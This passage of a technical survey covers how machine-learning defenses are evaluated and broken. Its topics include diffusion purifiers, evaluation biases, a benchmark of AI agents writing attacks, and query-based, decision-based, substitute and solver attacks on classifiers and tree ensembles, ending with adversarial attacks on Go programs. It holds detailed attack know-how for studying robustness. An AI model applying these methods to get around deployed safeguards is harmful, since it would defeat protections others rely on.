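Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, attribute the reported robustness to two testing errors: using inaccurate gradients, and judging each altered image by a single random purification when an attacker may be able to submit the same image repeatedly. For example, if the defense mislabels an image in 20% of its random runs, it will usually pass a single test, but an attacker who submits the image ten times has an 89% chance of at least one error. *DiffBreak* reports that the defense "collapses" once the tester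 accounts for randomness and repeated submissions.

Other researchers agree that earlier tests of purification were inadequate, but they don't all blame the same step. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, object to EOT itself, because averaging over all the random purifications can point the attack in a poor direction. If the useful slope is +4 in half the runs and −4 in the other half, the average is zero. Their attack concentrates on the more vulnerable purifications instead. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested attackers who know the random choices in advance, and concluded that the defense relies on randomness to evade attacks and does little to remove adversarial changes.

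*TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a DiffPure variant under the low-frequency attack from *DiffBreak*, which makes smooth changes that a purifier has trouble removing. The attack limits how different the image looks rather than how much each pixel changes, so the result shows a serious weakness but doesn't refute a claim of robustness to per-pixel changes of at most 8/255. *TARO* also proposes a new purifier, which kept substantially more accuracy in the paper's own tests.

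In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked one diffusion purifier and transferred the images to others, with every purifier feeding the same classifier. At a per-pixel limit of only 4/255, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. That average covers simple filters and image compression as well as diffusion purifiers.

### What explains the repeated failures?

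The simplest explanation is that inventors test their own defenses and have little reason to keep testing once the result looks good. One of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues tested in 2020 trained several networks to disagree with one another. Its inventors had reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.01. They had used ten PGD steps, each a tenth of the limit, so a pixel could reach the edge of its range only by moving in the same direction at every step. Tramèr and colleagues needed no insight into the defense to break it. Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%, using 250 steps cut it to 10%, and adding repeated runs and a second type of attack cut it to 0%.

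People are more likely to look for a bug when a result disappoints them. A defense's inventor who sees surprisingly low accuracy will probably check the code, while a bug that raises accuracy can easily survive until publication. Peer review may add to the effect, since Carlini argues that reviewers find a claim of near-perfect robustness more tempting than a small improvement. The same bias can affect attackers. The first attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere had an error that made the attack look stronger, and one of the defense's inventors found it.

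Software faults caused several of the largest errors, but they don't explain why nobody noticed those errors. Sabre's results showed obvious warning signs. Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 evaluation checklist and images from the Sabre paper, told it where to look, and asked for one concern. Its answers were the impossible accuracy at a limit of 0.5 and the improvement under attack. Sabre's inventors objected to using a language model to judge research, although Carlini had checked both answers himself.

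Standard attack suites contributed by giving inventors a reason to stop testing. The defense Ensemble Everything Everywhere kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, nearly six times its accuracy under an attack built for it. AutoAttack had also been tested on four of the thirteen defenses from 2020, and it only partly broke two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. An attack adapted to an earlier defense can become another standard test when someone reuses it unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues argue informally that for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. Language model defenses that withstood fixed attacks have also failed against stronger ones. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, cites a rise in attack success from 2% to 50% on one defended model.

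The computing resources needed for an attack matter most for diffusion purifiers. Wang, Zheng and colleagues list eleven and mark nine as prone to running out of memory when an attacker computes their gradients. Limited resources can also hold back the people checking a defense. Tramèr and colleagues left one version of the ME-Net defense untested because training it would have taken about ten years of processor time. But limited resources can't explain the failure of Sabre, which a one-line change was enough to break, or of the defense that its inventors had attacked with only ten steps. In those cases a check requiring little computation would have exposed the problem, and more likely nobody looked hard for it before publication.

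### How much robustness survived?

Some defenses kept part of their claimed accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues did not claim that the underlying ideas were worthless, and several results from 2020 stayed well above zero on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255:

| Defense | Accuracy in earlier tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup inference | About 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% |
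| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, with a separate classifier | 30% | 11% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, detectors only | 55% | 37% |

The new defense was often not responsible for the accuracy that remained under attack. Mixup inference blends each input with other images before classifying it, but its underlying network already kept 42.5% accuracy without the blending. ME-Net discards random pixels and fills them in again. Combined with adversarial training, it did worse than adversarial training alone, which kept over 40%. The detectors-only version of asymmetrical adversarial training also did worse than ordinary adversarial training.

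ME-Net without adversarial training may have produced a small real gain. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the pixel processing and attacked only the underlying network, they could not reduce its accuracy below 10%. Training on incomplete images seems to have made that network slightly harder to fool. Other ideas may also improve with more work. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (Philippon and Gagné, 2023) revisits error-correcting codes with a different design and reports better robustness than regular ensembles under adaptive attacks.

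Among defenses without a proof of robustness, adversarial training remains the main one to have survived repeated adaptive attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes, however, that adversarial training scales poorly to larger models and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

### Can AI agents test defenses?

If inventors are poor judges of their own defenses, easier independent testing would help. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured whether AI agents could provide it. An agent receives a defense paper and its code, and must write a program that produces adversarial examples. Anyone can then check the attack by measuring the defense's accuracy on those images.

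To build the benchmark, they searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 distinct defenses with public code. Most still would not run after a few hours of work, often because the code depended on outdated software. That left 51 working implementations from 46 papers, and they added 24 simplified ones from a course on evaluating robustness.

| Agent | Success on published code | Success on course exercises |
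|---|---|---|
| Best agent on published code | 21% | 54% |
| Agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |

These scores date from March 2025 and are weak evidence of what newer models can do. The agent that did better on the exercises did worse on published code, so success against clean implementations was a poor predictor of success against messy ones. Some of the defenses already had published attacks, but giving the agents the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve their results. Carlini, Rando and colleagues warn against treating a success on the benchmark as a definitive break of the defense, because they may have used simplified versions or poor settings for some defenses.

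## How do you search for failures without gradients?

Most of the attacks described so far worked by finding a better gradient, for instance by rewriting the loss or putting a smooth function in place of a faulty step. Some systems have no gradient to repair. A decision tree jumps from one answer to another, and a commercial image service may return nothing but a label. An attacker can still estimate a gradient from the outputs, follow the final decisions alone, attack a smooth imitation of the system, or have a solver find the error exactly. (Against game-playing programs, attackers usually train an adversary.)

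### Three voting trees

A decision tree classifies an input by asking yes-or-no questions about its values. A tree ensemble adds up the outputs of several trees. Suppose an ensemble has three trees, each with a single question about an input with two values, x₁ and x₂:

| Tree | Votes +1 if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| First | x₁ is above 0.50 | −1 |
| Second | x₁ is above 0.53 | −1 |
| Third | x₂ is above 0.70 | −1 |

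The label is the sign of the total vote. For the input (0.56, 0.40), the trees vote +1, +1 and −1, so the label is positive. The threat model allows each value to change by up to 0.05, so x₁ can range from 0.51 to 0.61 and x₂ from 0.35 to 0.45. Within those limits, the first tree always votes +1 and the third always votes −1, so the label depends on the second. Lowering x₁ to 0.53 changes the second tree's vote to −1, which makes the total −1 and the label negative.

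The total is constant around the input, so its gradient is zero and PGD never moves. Each random guess has a 20% chance of finding an error, because the errors lie between x₁ = 0.51 and 0.53, a fifth of the permitted range. Enumeration always finds one. Only one of the three thresholds, 0.53, falls inside the permitted range, so the attacker needs to try just one point on each side of it. The model isn't robust even though PGD fails, since the nearest error is only 0.03 away.

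### Estimating a gradient from outputs

If a system returns a score, an attacker can measure its slope by nudging one value up and down and comparing the results. For a loss f and a small distance h, the two-sided finite difference for value i is

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ ( f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

where eᵢ changes value i alone. Each value takes two queries. A 32 by 32 color image has 3,072 values, so one full gradient costs 6,144 queries, and a 40-step attack costs 245,760. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, calculated 536,406 queries for one gradient on the 299 by 299 images that a large ImageNet network takes. At 10 milliseconds per query, a single step would last about an hour and a half.

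Their attack avoids most of this work by not computing the full gradient. It picks pixel values at random, in practice 128 at a time, estimates the slope for each with two queries and updates them immediately. For large images, it searches for a small pattern of noise, such as 32 by 32 pixels, and stretches it over the whole picture. This cuts the number of unknowns from 268,203 to 3,072, but the smaller search space may contain no adversarial example. One attempt to make a network mislabel a picture of a bagel failed at 32 by 32. Chen, Zhang and colleagues used the failed pattern to identify the pixels that mattered most, then favored those pixels when searching for a 64 by 64 pattern.

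SPSA, the attack that Yadav and colleagues used to check kernel machines for masking, changes all the values at once. The attacker draws a direction v by choosing +1 or −1 at random for each value, and computes

g = v · ( f(x + δv) − f(x − δv) ) / 2δ

Each estimate takes two queries, however many values the input has. Because a single estimate mixes the effects of all the values, the attacker averages estimates from many directions, takes a step and projects the result back into the permitted range.

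On the voting trees, let f be the total vote, which the attacker wants to lower, and let δ be 0.04. For v = (+1, +1), the two probes are (0.60, 0.44) and (0.52, 0.36), with totals of +1 and −1, so the estimate is 2/0.08 = 25 for both x₁ and x₂. For v = (+1, −1), it is 25 for x₁ and −25 for x₂. The average is (25, 0), so the attacker correctly lowers x₁ and ignores x₂. If δ were below 0.03, neither probe would cross the threshold at 0.53, and every estimate would be zero. Finite differences also give zero when the step h is too small to cross the threshold, and *ZOO* sets h at 0.0001. A wide probe can therefore detect a jump that a narrow one misses, although it estimates the slope of a smooth model less accurately.

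*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) used SPSA on two defenses that blocked ordinary gradient attacks. On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 2/255, SPSA cut the accuracy of JPEG compression to 0%, from 15% under a transfer attack. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, it cut the accuracy of PixelDefend to 10%, from 75% under a transferred one-step attack. Athalye and colleagues had already reduced accuracy about as much with BPDA. SPSA needed so much computation on PixelDefend that Uesato and colleagues tested only 100 images, and they warned that a longer run might find more adversarial examples.

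The number of queries greatly affects the result. Uesato and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet images, again at 2/255, with up to 300 steps. Without an attack, the network was 75% accurate.

| Estimates averaged per step | Accuracy under SPSA | Accuracy under ZOO |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 10% |

With 256 estimates per step, ZOO makes an ordinary network look almost perfectly robust, though the test left out some of ZOO's shortcuts for large images. A tester who had no gradient attack for comparison could easily conclude that the model was strong when the attack had simply used too few queries. Uesato and colleagues used 8,192 directions per step in their main experiments. That is more queries than full finite differences would need on a CIFAR-10 image, but they chose the settings for reliability rather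 than efficiency.

An adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues' design kept 51% accuracy under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and SPSA beat PGD on only 0.2% of images. This fits the earlier evidence that the network does not mask its gradients. Uesato and colleagues add that the lack of a gradient also hurts the defender, because gradient-free attacks are orders of magnitude too slow for adversarial training.

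### Using only the final decision

Many services return a label and no score. Nudging a pixel then almost never changes the output, so the attacker has no slope to measure. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, solved this by starting from an error and moving toward the original image. Their Boundary Attack works as follows:

1. The attacker finds any image that the model gets wrong, however different from the original. Random noise usually works. For a targeted attack, the attacker starts from a real image of the target class.
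2. The attacker takes a small random step sideways, keeping the distance to the original the same.
3. If the model is still wrong, the attacker takes a small step toward the original.
4. The attacker keeps the new image if the model still gets it wrong and otherwise goes back, then repeats from the second step.

The attack moves in small steps along the boundary between inputs the model misclassifies and inputs it classifies correctly. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the sideways steps, about half of them should lead to inputs that are still misclassified. When far fewer do, the attack shortens its steps.

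Moving inward quickly finds the error in the voting trees. Suppose the attacker knows that (0.20, 0.40) gets a negative label. Repeatedly halving the distance to the original input gives points with x₁ values of 0.38, 0.47 and 0.515, all of which get a negative label. The third is 0.045 from the original's x₁ value of 0.56, which is within the limit. The flat stretch around the original input didn't matter because the search started outside it.

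Defensive distillation gave almost no protection against the Boundary Attack, which never uses the saturated probabilities. The attack needed changes about 8% larger on a distilled MNIST network than on an ordinary one, and 52% larger on a distilled CIFAR-10 network. Brendel and colleagues argue that score-based attacks are easier to block, because some training methods create a plateau around each image where even numerical estimates of the slope fail.

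The Boundary Attack's main weakness is the number of queries it needs. On ResNet-50, it used about 1.2 million queries per image to reach its smallest change, while DeepFool, a gradient attack, needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes. It needed far fewer queries to reach a change that people can barely see. The attack can also miss the closest adversarial example. In ten runs on the same image, it ended at two different adversarial examples, at similar distances from the original.

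Much of the waste comes from the rejected steps, which the Boundary Attack throws away. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, made use of them. Each round has three parts:

1. A binary search between the current adversarial image and the original finds a point very close to the boundary.
2. The attacker adds B small random changes u₁, …, u_B to that point and records φ, which is +1 if the model is wrong and −1 if it is right. The average (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b)·u_b approximates the direction that leads most directly into the region of errors.
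3. The attacker jumps in that direction, halving the jump until the model gets the result wrong, and begins the next round from there.

Labels are enough to find a direction here because the point lies near the boundary, so the random changes fall on both sides of it. Far from the boundary, the changes would all produce the same label, which gives no information about direction.

On a CIFAR-10 network, the median Euclidean length of the change to an image after 1,000 queries was 0.56 for the newer HopSkipJumpAttack and 2.78 for the Boundary Attack. After 20,000 queries, the medians were 0.13 and 0.27. When each pixel could change by at most 8/255, HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on about 70% of images with 1,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack needed 20,000 to reach that rate. The number of queries matters in practice because services can limit how fast an attacker sends them. In 2019 Google's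 image service accepted 1,800 requests per minute, so 1,000 queries would have taken about half a minute and 1.2 million about 11 hours.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright also attacked defended MNIST networks using only the predicted labels, changing each pixel by at most 0.3. On a distilled network, the attack succeeded on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000. On an adversarially trained network, it succeeded on 11.0% of images with 50,000 queries, compared with 7.4% for a multi-step gradient attack, so it found errors that the gradient attack missed.

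Their conclusion that masked gradients, random gradients and non-differentiable steps are not barriers to their attack is too strong for randomized models. On one defense that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image, the attack became unstable because labels near the boundary change from one query to the next, so the binary search can't locate it. They had to make the search coarser. Their proof that the attack converges also assumes a smooth boundary and access to the gradient, so it does not cover a tree ensemble. They point out that a developer could block all attacks of this type by limiting queries near the boundary or returning "unknown" for uncertain inputs, but neither would remove the model's errors.

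Later decision-based attacks were mainly designed to use fewer queries. *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of Face Forgery Detection with Decision-based Black-box Attacks* (2023) describes RayS as searching a discrete set of directions without estimating a gradient. In *ADBA* (2024), the attacker compares two directions by testing both at the same distance from the original input, without finding the exact boundary. If only one fools the model, that direction is better.

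### Attacking a smooth substitute

The third approach, the substitute attack of Papernot and colleagues, uses its queries to train a copy of the target. Only the copy needs a gradient, so the target can be a tree ensemble or any other program that returns labels.

For the voting trees, the attacker could ask for the labels of a few dozen inputs and fit a smooth curve to them as a substitute for the ensemble. A reasonable curve rises with x₁, so a gradient attack on it lowers x₁. Suppose the curve places the change of label at 0.55. An attacker who stops as soon as the substitute's label changes might submit 0.54, which the real ensemble still labels positive, while one who lowers x₁ as far as allowed submits 0.51 and succeeds. This is why examples that fool the substitute by a wide margin transfer better.

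The attacker makes most of the queries while training the substitute. In the original method, the number of images the attacker must have labeled doubles every round, so n starting images need n·2^ρ queries after ρ rounds. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) slows this growth by adding only a fixed number κ of images per round after the first σ rounds, for a total of n·2^σ + κ·(ρ − σ). With 100 starting images and nine rounds, the original method takes 51,200 queries. If the attacker stops doubling after three rounds and adds 400 images in each later round, the total falls to 3,200. Once the substitute is trained, the attacker can use it on any number of inputs without further queries, while SPSA and the Boundary Attack need new queries for each image.

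An attack on a substitute model fails when the substitute and the defended model make different errors. Uesato and colleagues found an extreme case in a defense that won a 2017 competition by cleaning images with a second network before classifying them. Its inventors had tested it with adversarial examples made on the undefended classifier. Under that kind of attack, it kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet. The cleaning network was smooth, so Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the two networks together, and accuracy fell to 0%. The first attack had done nothing to make the substitute resemble the defended model. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) instead trains substitutes for defenses that obfuscate their gradients, including Defense-GAN and thermometer encoding.

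A good copy is also harder to train when the images are varied. Brendel and colleagues noted in 2017 that training a substitute on synthetic images had worked on MNIST, where images of the same digit look much alike, but that nobody had shown it working on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. When an attack using a copy fails, the tester therefore can't tell from that failure whether the target is robust or the copy is poor.

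### Solving for the error exactly

An attacker who can read a tree ensemble's thresholds can search systematically instead of guessing. The thresholds divide the input space into a finite number of boxes, and all inputs in the same box get the same output. The voting trees create six boxes, two of which overlap the permitted range. Checking every box is infeasible for a larger model, though. If each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit had a single threshold in range, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶.

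*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) turns the problem into a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem where some variables must be whole numbers. The program has one variable for each question and one for each leaf, the end point where a tree gives its output. Constraints keep the answers consistent with one another, select one leaf per tree and require the trees' total output to have the wrong sign. A solver then finds the smallest change to the input that satisfies all the constraints, ruling out large groups of boxes at a time.

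Three variables are enough to describe the voting trees. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ equal 1 if x₁ ≤ 0.50, x₁ ≤ 0.53 and x₂ ≤ 0.70 respectively, and 0 otherwise. Any x₁ at or below 0.50 is also at or below 0.53, so p₁ ≤ p₂. The total vote is 3 − 2(p₁ + p₂ + p₃), which is negative when at least two of the variables equal 1. At the original input they are 0, 0 and 1. The smallest change that produces a second 1 is lowering x₁ by 0.03, which sets p₂ to 1. The calculation therefore finds an adversarial example and proves that no smaller change would work. If the threat model had allowed a change of only 0.02, the same calculation would have certified the input as robust.

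Kantchelian and colleagues tested the method on models that tell handwritten 2s from 6s. For each of 100 correctly classified digits, the solver found the smallest change that would fool each of two models, an ensemble of 1,000 trees and a forest of 80 larger trees. Both had error rates of 0.25% or less on ordinary digits, yet they were the easiest models to fool under all four measures of distance the paper used. The comparison with neural networks is somewhat unfair because the paper attacked the networks with gradient descent, which may have missed smaller changes. But the tree models were also easier to fool than linear classifiers and combinations of them, for which the solver could also find the exact smallest change.

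Exact search can take too long. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that finding an input with a given label is NP-complete for tree ensembles, so no known method is fast in every case. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of m clauses, each with three variables. They turn each clause into a tree that outputs +1 if the clause is true and −m if it is false. One false clause outweighs all the others, so the total is positive only if every clause is true. A fast method for finding a positive input would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

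They also built a faster, approximate search that changes one value at a time, always choosing the change that helps the attack most. They used it to train a hardened ensemble on more than 11 million altered digits. The exact solver failed to finish on this model after a day on a six-core processor, so they limited it to an hour and reported the smallest change found by then. By that measure, an attacker had to alter more pixels to fool the hardened model than any other model in the study, but the figure could be too high because the unfinished search may have missed an error that needs fewer pixels. When they measured the size of the changes instead of the number of pixels, the hardened model was easier to fool than the original ensemble, and a longer search could only have made the hardened model look worse.

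### Flat regions without gradients

Gradient-free searches can also lack the information they need. Suppose a model has twenty input values, each starting at 0.56 and allowed to vary between 0.51 and 0.61, and its output changes only when all twenty are at 0.53 or below. Under uniform random sampling, each value has a 20% chance of being that low, so the chance that all twenty are is 0.2²⁰, or about one in 10¹⁴.

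| Search | Result |
|---|---|
| Random sampling in the permitted range | About one success in 10¹⁴ tries |
| Finite differences, one value at a time | No signal at any probe width |
| SPSA with δ at 0.04 | A signal from one direction in 524,288 |
| Binary search from a point where every value is 0.20 | An error after three queries |
| A solver that can read the conditions | An error immediately |

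Finite differences fail because moving one value leaves the other nineteen conditions unmet. SPSA moves all the values together, but it detects a change only when all twenty random signs agree. If the model also returned the number of conditions met, an attacker could solve the problem in about twenty queries by lowering one value at a time by 0.04 and keeping each change that raised the count.

The binary search succeeds only because the errors extend far beyond the permitted range, where the attacker can find one to start from. Suppose the model erred only when all twenty values lay between 0.51 and 0.53. Every query outside that region would return the same answer, so the attacker would have no nearby boundary to follow and a substitute model would have no variation to learn. An attacker who could read the conditions would still find an error immediately, but one who saw only labels would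 have to guess. Even a billion failed queries would be almost no evidence that the model was robust.

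## What replaces gradient attacks on a tree-search planner?

The best Go programs give an attacker no useful gradient, even if the attacker can read all their code and weights. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. They compete to surround territory, and they capture enemy stones by completely surrounding them. Most strong programs follow the design of AlphaZero, in which a neural network guides Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a search through possible continuations. Instead of following a gradient, attackers have tried looking for positions that the program misjudges or training another player to beat it.

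### How the program chooses a move

The network takes a position and returns a prior for each legal move, which is a probability reflecting how promising the move looks, and a value, which estimates the chance that the player to move will win. The program could simply play the move with the highest prior. It plays much better if it uses the priors and values to look ahead, building a tree of positions that might follow. The number of search steps it spends on a move is its number of visits. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each visit into four phases:

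1. **Selection:** starting from the current position, the program follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position it has not yet examined.
2. **Expansion:** it adds that position to the tree.
3. **Evaluation:** the network estimates the position's value.
4. **Backup:** the program adds this value to the running average of every move on the path, reversing it at each turn because a good position for one player is bad for the other.

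During selection, the program uses a rule called PUCT. In position s, it follows the move a with the highest score

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value found so far after move a, and P(s, a) is the prior the network assigns to that move. N(s) counts the visits to the position, as in *AlphaViT* (2024), though some programs define it as the sum of the visits to the moves. N(s, a) counts the visits that continued with move a. The first term favors moves that have turned out well. The second favors moves with a high prior, and it shrinks as a move collects visits, so the program eventually tries others. The exploration constant c sets the balance between the two terms. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) traces the rule to a 2011 paper by Rosin. When the search ends, the program plays the move with the most visits.

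### An example with two moves

Suppose a position has two legal moves, with priors of 0.6 and 0.4. For simplicity, every visit to the first move returns a value of 0.55 and every visit to the second returns 0.50. The exploration constant is 1, and the position starts with a visit count of 1 before the search begins.

On the first visit, the scores are 0.55 + 0.6 = 1.15 and 0.50 + 0.4 = 0.90, so the program follows the first move. Now N(s) is 2 and the first move has one visit, which lowers its score to 0.97, while the second move's score rises to 1.07, so the program follows the second move. After ten choices, the first move has seven visits and the second has three, so the program plays the first.

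An attacker would like to know how the result changes when the second move's value rises:

| Value of the second move | Visits to each move | Move played |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 7 and 3 | First |
| 0.501 | 7 and 3 | First |
| 0.510 | 6 and 4 | First |
| 0.600 | 6 and 4 | First |
| 0.720 | 4 and 6 | Second |

An increase of 0.001 changes nothing, and an increase of 0.01 shifts one visit, but the program still plays the first move. Visit counts are whole numbers, so they stay the same over a range of values and then jump, and the chosen move changes even less often. The slope of the output is therefore zero almost everywhere, as it was for the rounded pixel.

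An attacker could try the BPDA approach and replace the visit counts with a smooth function, but the input would still be discrete. A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, and an attacker can't make tiny changes to a Go board because each point is empty, black or white.

An attacker who fools the network may not fool the whole program, because the search can correct a poor prior. In the example, a value of 0.60 makes the second move the better one. The program still plays the first move with ten visits, but would play the second with 100. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) notes that search improves on the network's own choices as long as the value estimates are accurate enough. An attack can therefore succeed by giving the good move such a low prior that the search runs out of visits before finding it, or by finding a kind of position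 that the network misjudges throughout the tree.

### Searching for altered positions

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, adapted adversarial examples to Go. They took positions from recorded games, added one or two stones that should make no difference, and checked whether the program then made a serious mistake. An attacker can make changes to an image that are too small to notice, but every added stone is visible, so Lan and colleagues needed another way to decide which changes were harmless.

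They used a second program as an examiner. This was KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, running with 800 visits per move. An altered position counted as a successful attack on the victim's choice of move if the examiner's estimates met these conditions:

- The added stones changed the chance of winning by no more than 0.1.
- In the original position, the victim's move cost it no more than 0.15.
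- In the altered position, the victim's move cost it at least 0.5.
- The victim's original move was still good in the altered position, and its new move would have been bad in the original one.

When Lan and colleagues added two stones, each had to be harmless by itself. They also placed the stones only inside territory that one player already controlled, where people can usually see that a stone is pointless. In a separate test, called a value attack, they looked for positions where the victim's estimate of its chance of winning was wrong by at least 0.5.

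The examiner can also be wrong about an altered position, particularly when it uses a network much like the victim's. Lan and colleagues therefore gave it a hint by making it consider the best move from the original position. If V(s′) is the examiner's value for the altered position and s″ is the position after that move, the corrected value is

max( V(s′), 1 − V(s″) )

The second term subtracts from 1 because it is now the opponent's turn. If the move still wins, the examiner finds this out even when it would not have tried the move unprompted. The hint let the attack find mistakes in the same program that served as the examiner.

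A typical game offered about 600,000 altered positions, too many for the slow examiner to check. Lan and colleagues went through each game backward and stopped considering any stone that gained something late in the game, because it would probably also have gained something earlier. They also used the victim's fast answer to rule out positions without calling the examiner. Suppose a value attack requires the victim to be wrong by at least 0.7 on the altered position, while the examiner's values for the original and altered positions may differ by at most 0.1. The victim's value for the altered position must then be at least 0.6 away from the examiner's value for the original, which is already known. If it is closer, the attack cannot succeed and the examiner can skip the position. This test removed more than 99% of the altered positions, and the whole search was usually over 100 times faster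 than checking them all.

When four programs used their networks alone, the attack found a losing move in 92% to 97% of games by adding two stones. Search made the attack harder. The table gives the results for KataGo on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, had played against itself.

| Visits per move | Wrong estimate, up to two stones | Losing move, one stone | Losing move, up to two stones |
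|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 21% | 68% |

With a little search, KataGo did no better than its network alone, and sometimes slightly worse. At 50 visits, the attack became much less successful even though it tried far more positions. In one example from Lan and colleagues, the winning move's prior was so small that 50 visits were not enough to find the move. An unlimited search would always find the best move, so each result applies only to the number of visits tested.

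The percentages also sound more damaging than they are, because a game counts as broken if the attack found even one bad position among all the alterations to all the positions in that game. A 68% success rate at 50 visits means that the attack broke 13 of 19 games, not that KataGo goes wrong in 68% of altered positions.

Most of the mistakes were obvious to people. Three amateur players reviewed 100 adversarial examples chosen at random from all the experiments. They agreed that the added stones were pointless, quickly in 90% of cases and after longer thought in the rest. They recognized all of the victim's new moves as losing when it was a network alone, but could confirm only 70% when it used search. For the other 30%, the only evidence of a mistake was the examiner's evaluation, and the examiner is a Go program that can also be wrong.

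*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) objects that these positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network takes the recent moves as input as well as the board. The attack adds one move for each side, either a stone or a pass, so the history always includes a strange move that the victim supposedly chose. An attacker who could dictate the victim's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

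An experiment by Lan and colleagues supports this objection. They noticed that the networks relied heavily on the last move played. When they averaged the network's priors over two orders of the recent moves, the attack's success rate against KataGo's network fell from 84% to 58% with one stone and from 100% to 89% with up to two. Part of the weakness therefore came from the unusual move history rather than the stones on the board.

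Whether the objection matters depends on what someone claims about the program. Lan and colleagues argue that a program which truly understands Go should find a decent move in any legal position, as a person can, and their examples show that KataGo sometimes fails to do so at low numbers of visits. The examples don't show that an opponent could beat KataGo, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no systematic way to steer a program into the positions they found.

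### Best response and exploitability

An opponent who can only make legal moves has to lead the victim into trouble while the victim chooses its own replies. The strategy that does this as well as possible is the best response. Let u(σ, π) be the average result for a player who uses strategy σ against a victim with strategy π. The best response is

b(π) = the σ that maximizes u(σ, π)

and the victim's exploitability is

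exploitability(π) = u(b(π), π) − v*

Here v* is the attacker's result if both sides play perfectly. In a zero-sum game, v* is zero if the players take each side equally often.

Suppose the victim in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent that always plays paper wins half the games, draws a quarter and loses a quarter. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the opponent averages 0.25, which is the victim's exploitability. A victim that plays each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero. In Go, an opponent that wins 90% of its games averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

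*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) defines the exploitability of a pair of strategies as the average amount the players could gain by switching to a best response. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) uses the sum instead of the average, so its figure for the same pair is twice as large.

Nobody can compute the best response exactly in Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. But an attacker can play any legal strategy against the victim and measure its average result, which can't exceed that of the best response. That average is therefore a lower bound on exploitability, just as accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

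### Why it helps to fix the victim

Finding a best response is much simpler if the victim's strategy stays the same. In each position, the victim chooses among its replies with fixed probabilities, so the attacker can treat it like the dice in a board game. The attacker sees a position, makes a move, sees the reply and eventually wins or loses. This is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, in which an agent learns by trial and error which choices lead to high rewards. Timbers and colleagues and *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) both explain that the best solution to this one-player problem is exactly a best response to the victim.

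The method does not need a gradient from the victim. The developer trains the adversary's network with its own gradient, computed from game results, so it does not matter that the victim's chosen move is flat almost everywhere. Those results do need to vary, however. A beginner that loses every game to a strong program gets the same reward whatever it does, which is the same difficulty a search has in a flat region. Developers can reduce this problem by starting with a weak version of the victim and strengthening it as the adversary improves, which is called a curriculum.

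If the victim also kept learning, the adversary would have to keep finding a new best response. Martin and Sandholm point out that a small change in one player's strategy can cause a large change in the best response to it. For example, if a victim plays rock 34% of the time and paper and scissors 33% each, the best response is to always play paper. If the extra percentage point moves from rock to paper, the best response is to always play scissors.

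Training with this method requires less access to the victim than a gradient attack does. Timbers and colleagues query the victim's policy for the probability of each move during the adversary's search. If the victim returns only a move, the attacker can query it repeatedly to estimate the probabilities, or train a copy of it. A poor copy weakens the adversary, but any games the adversary wins against the real victim still count as successful attacks.

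### A simple search for a best response in poker

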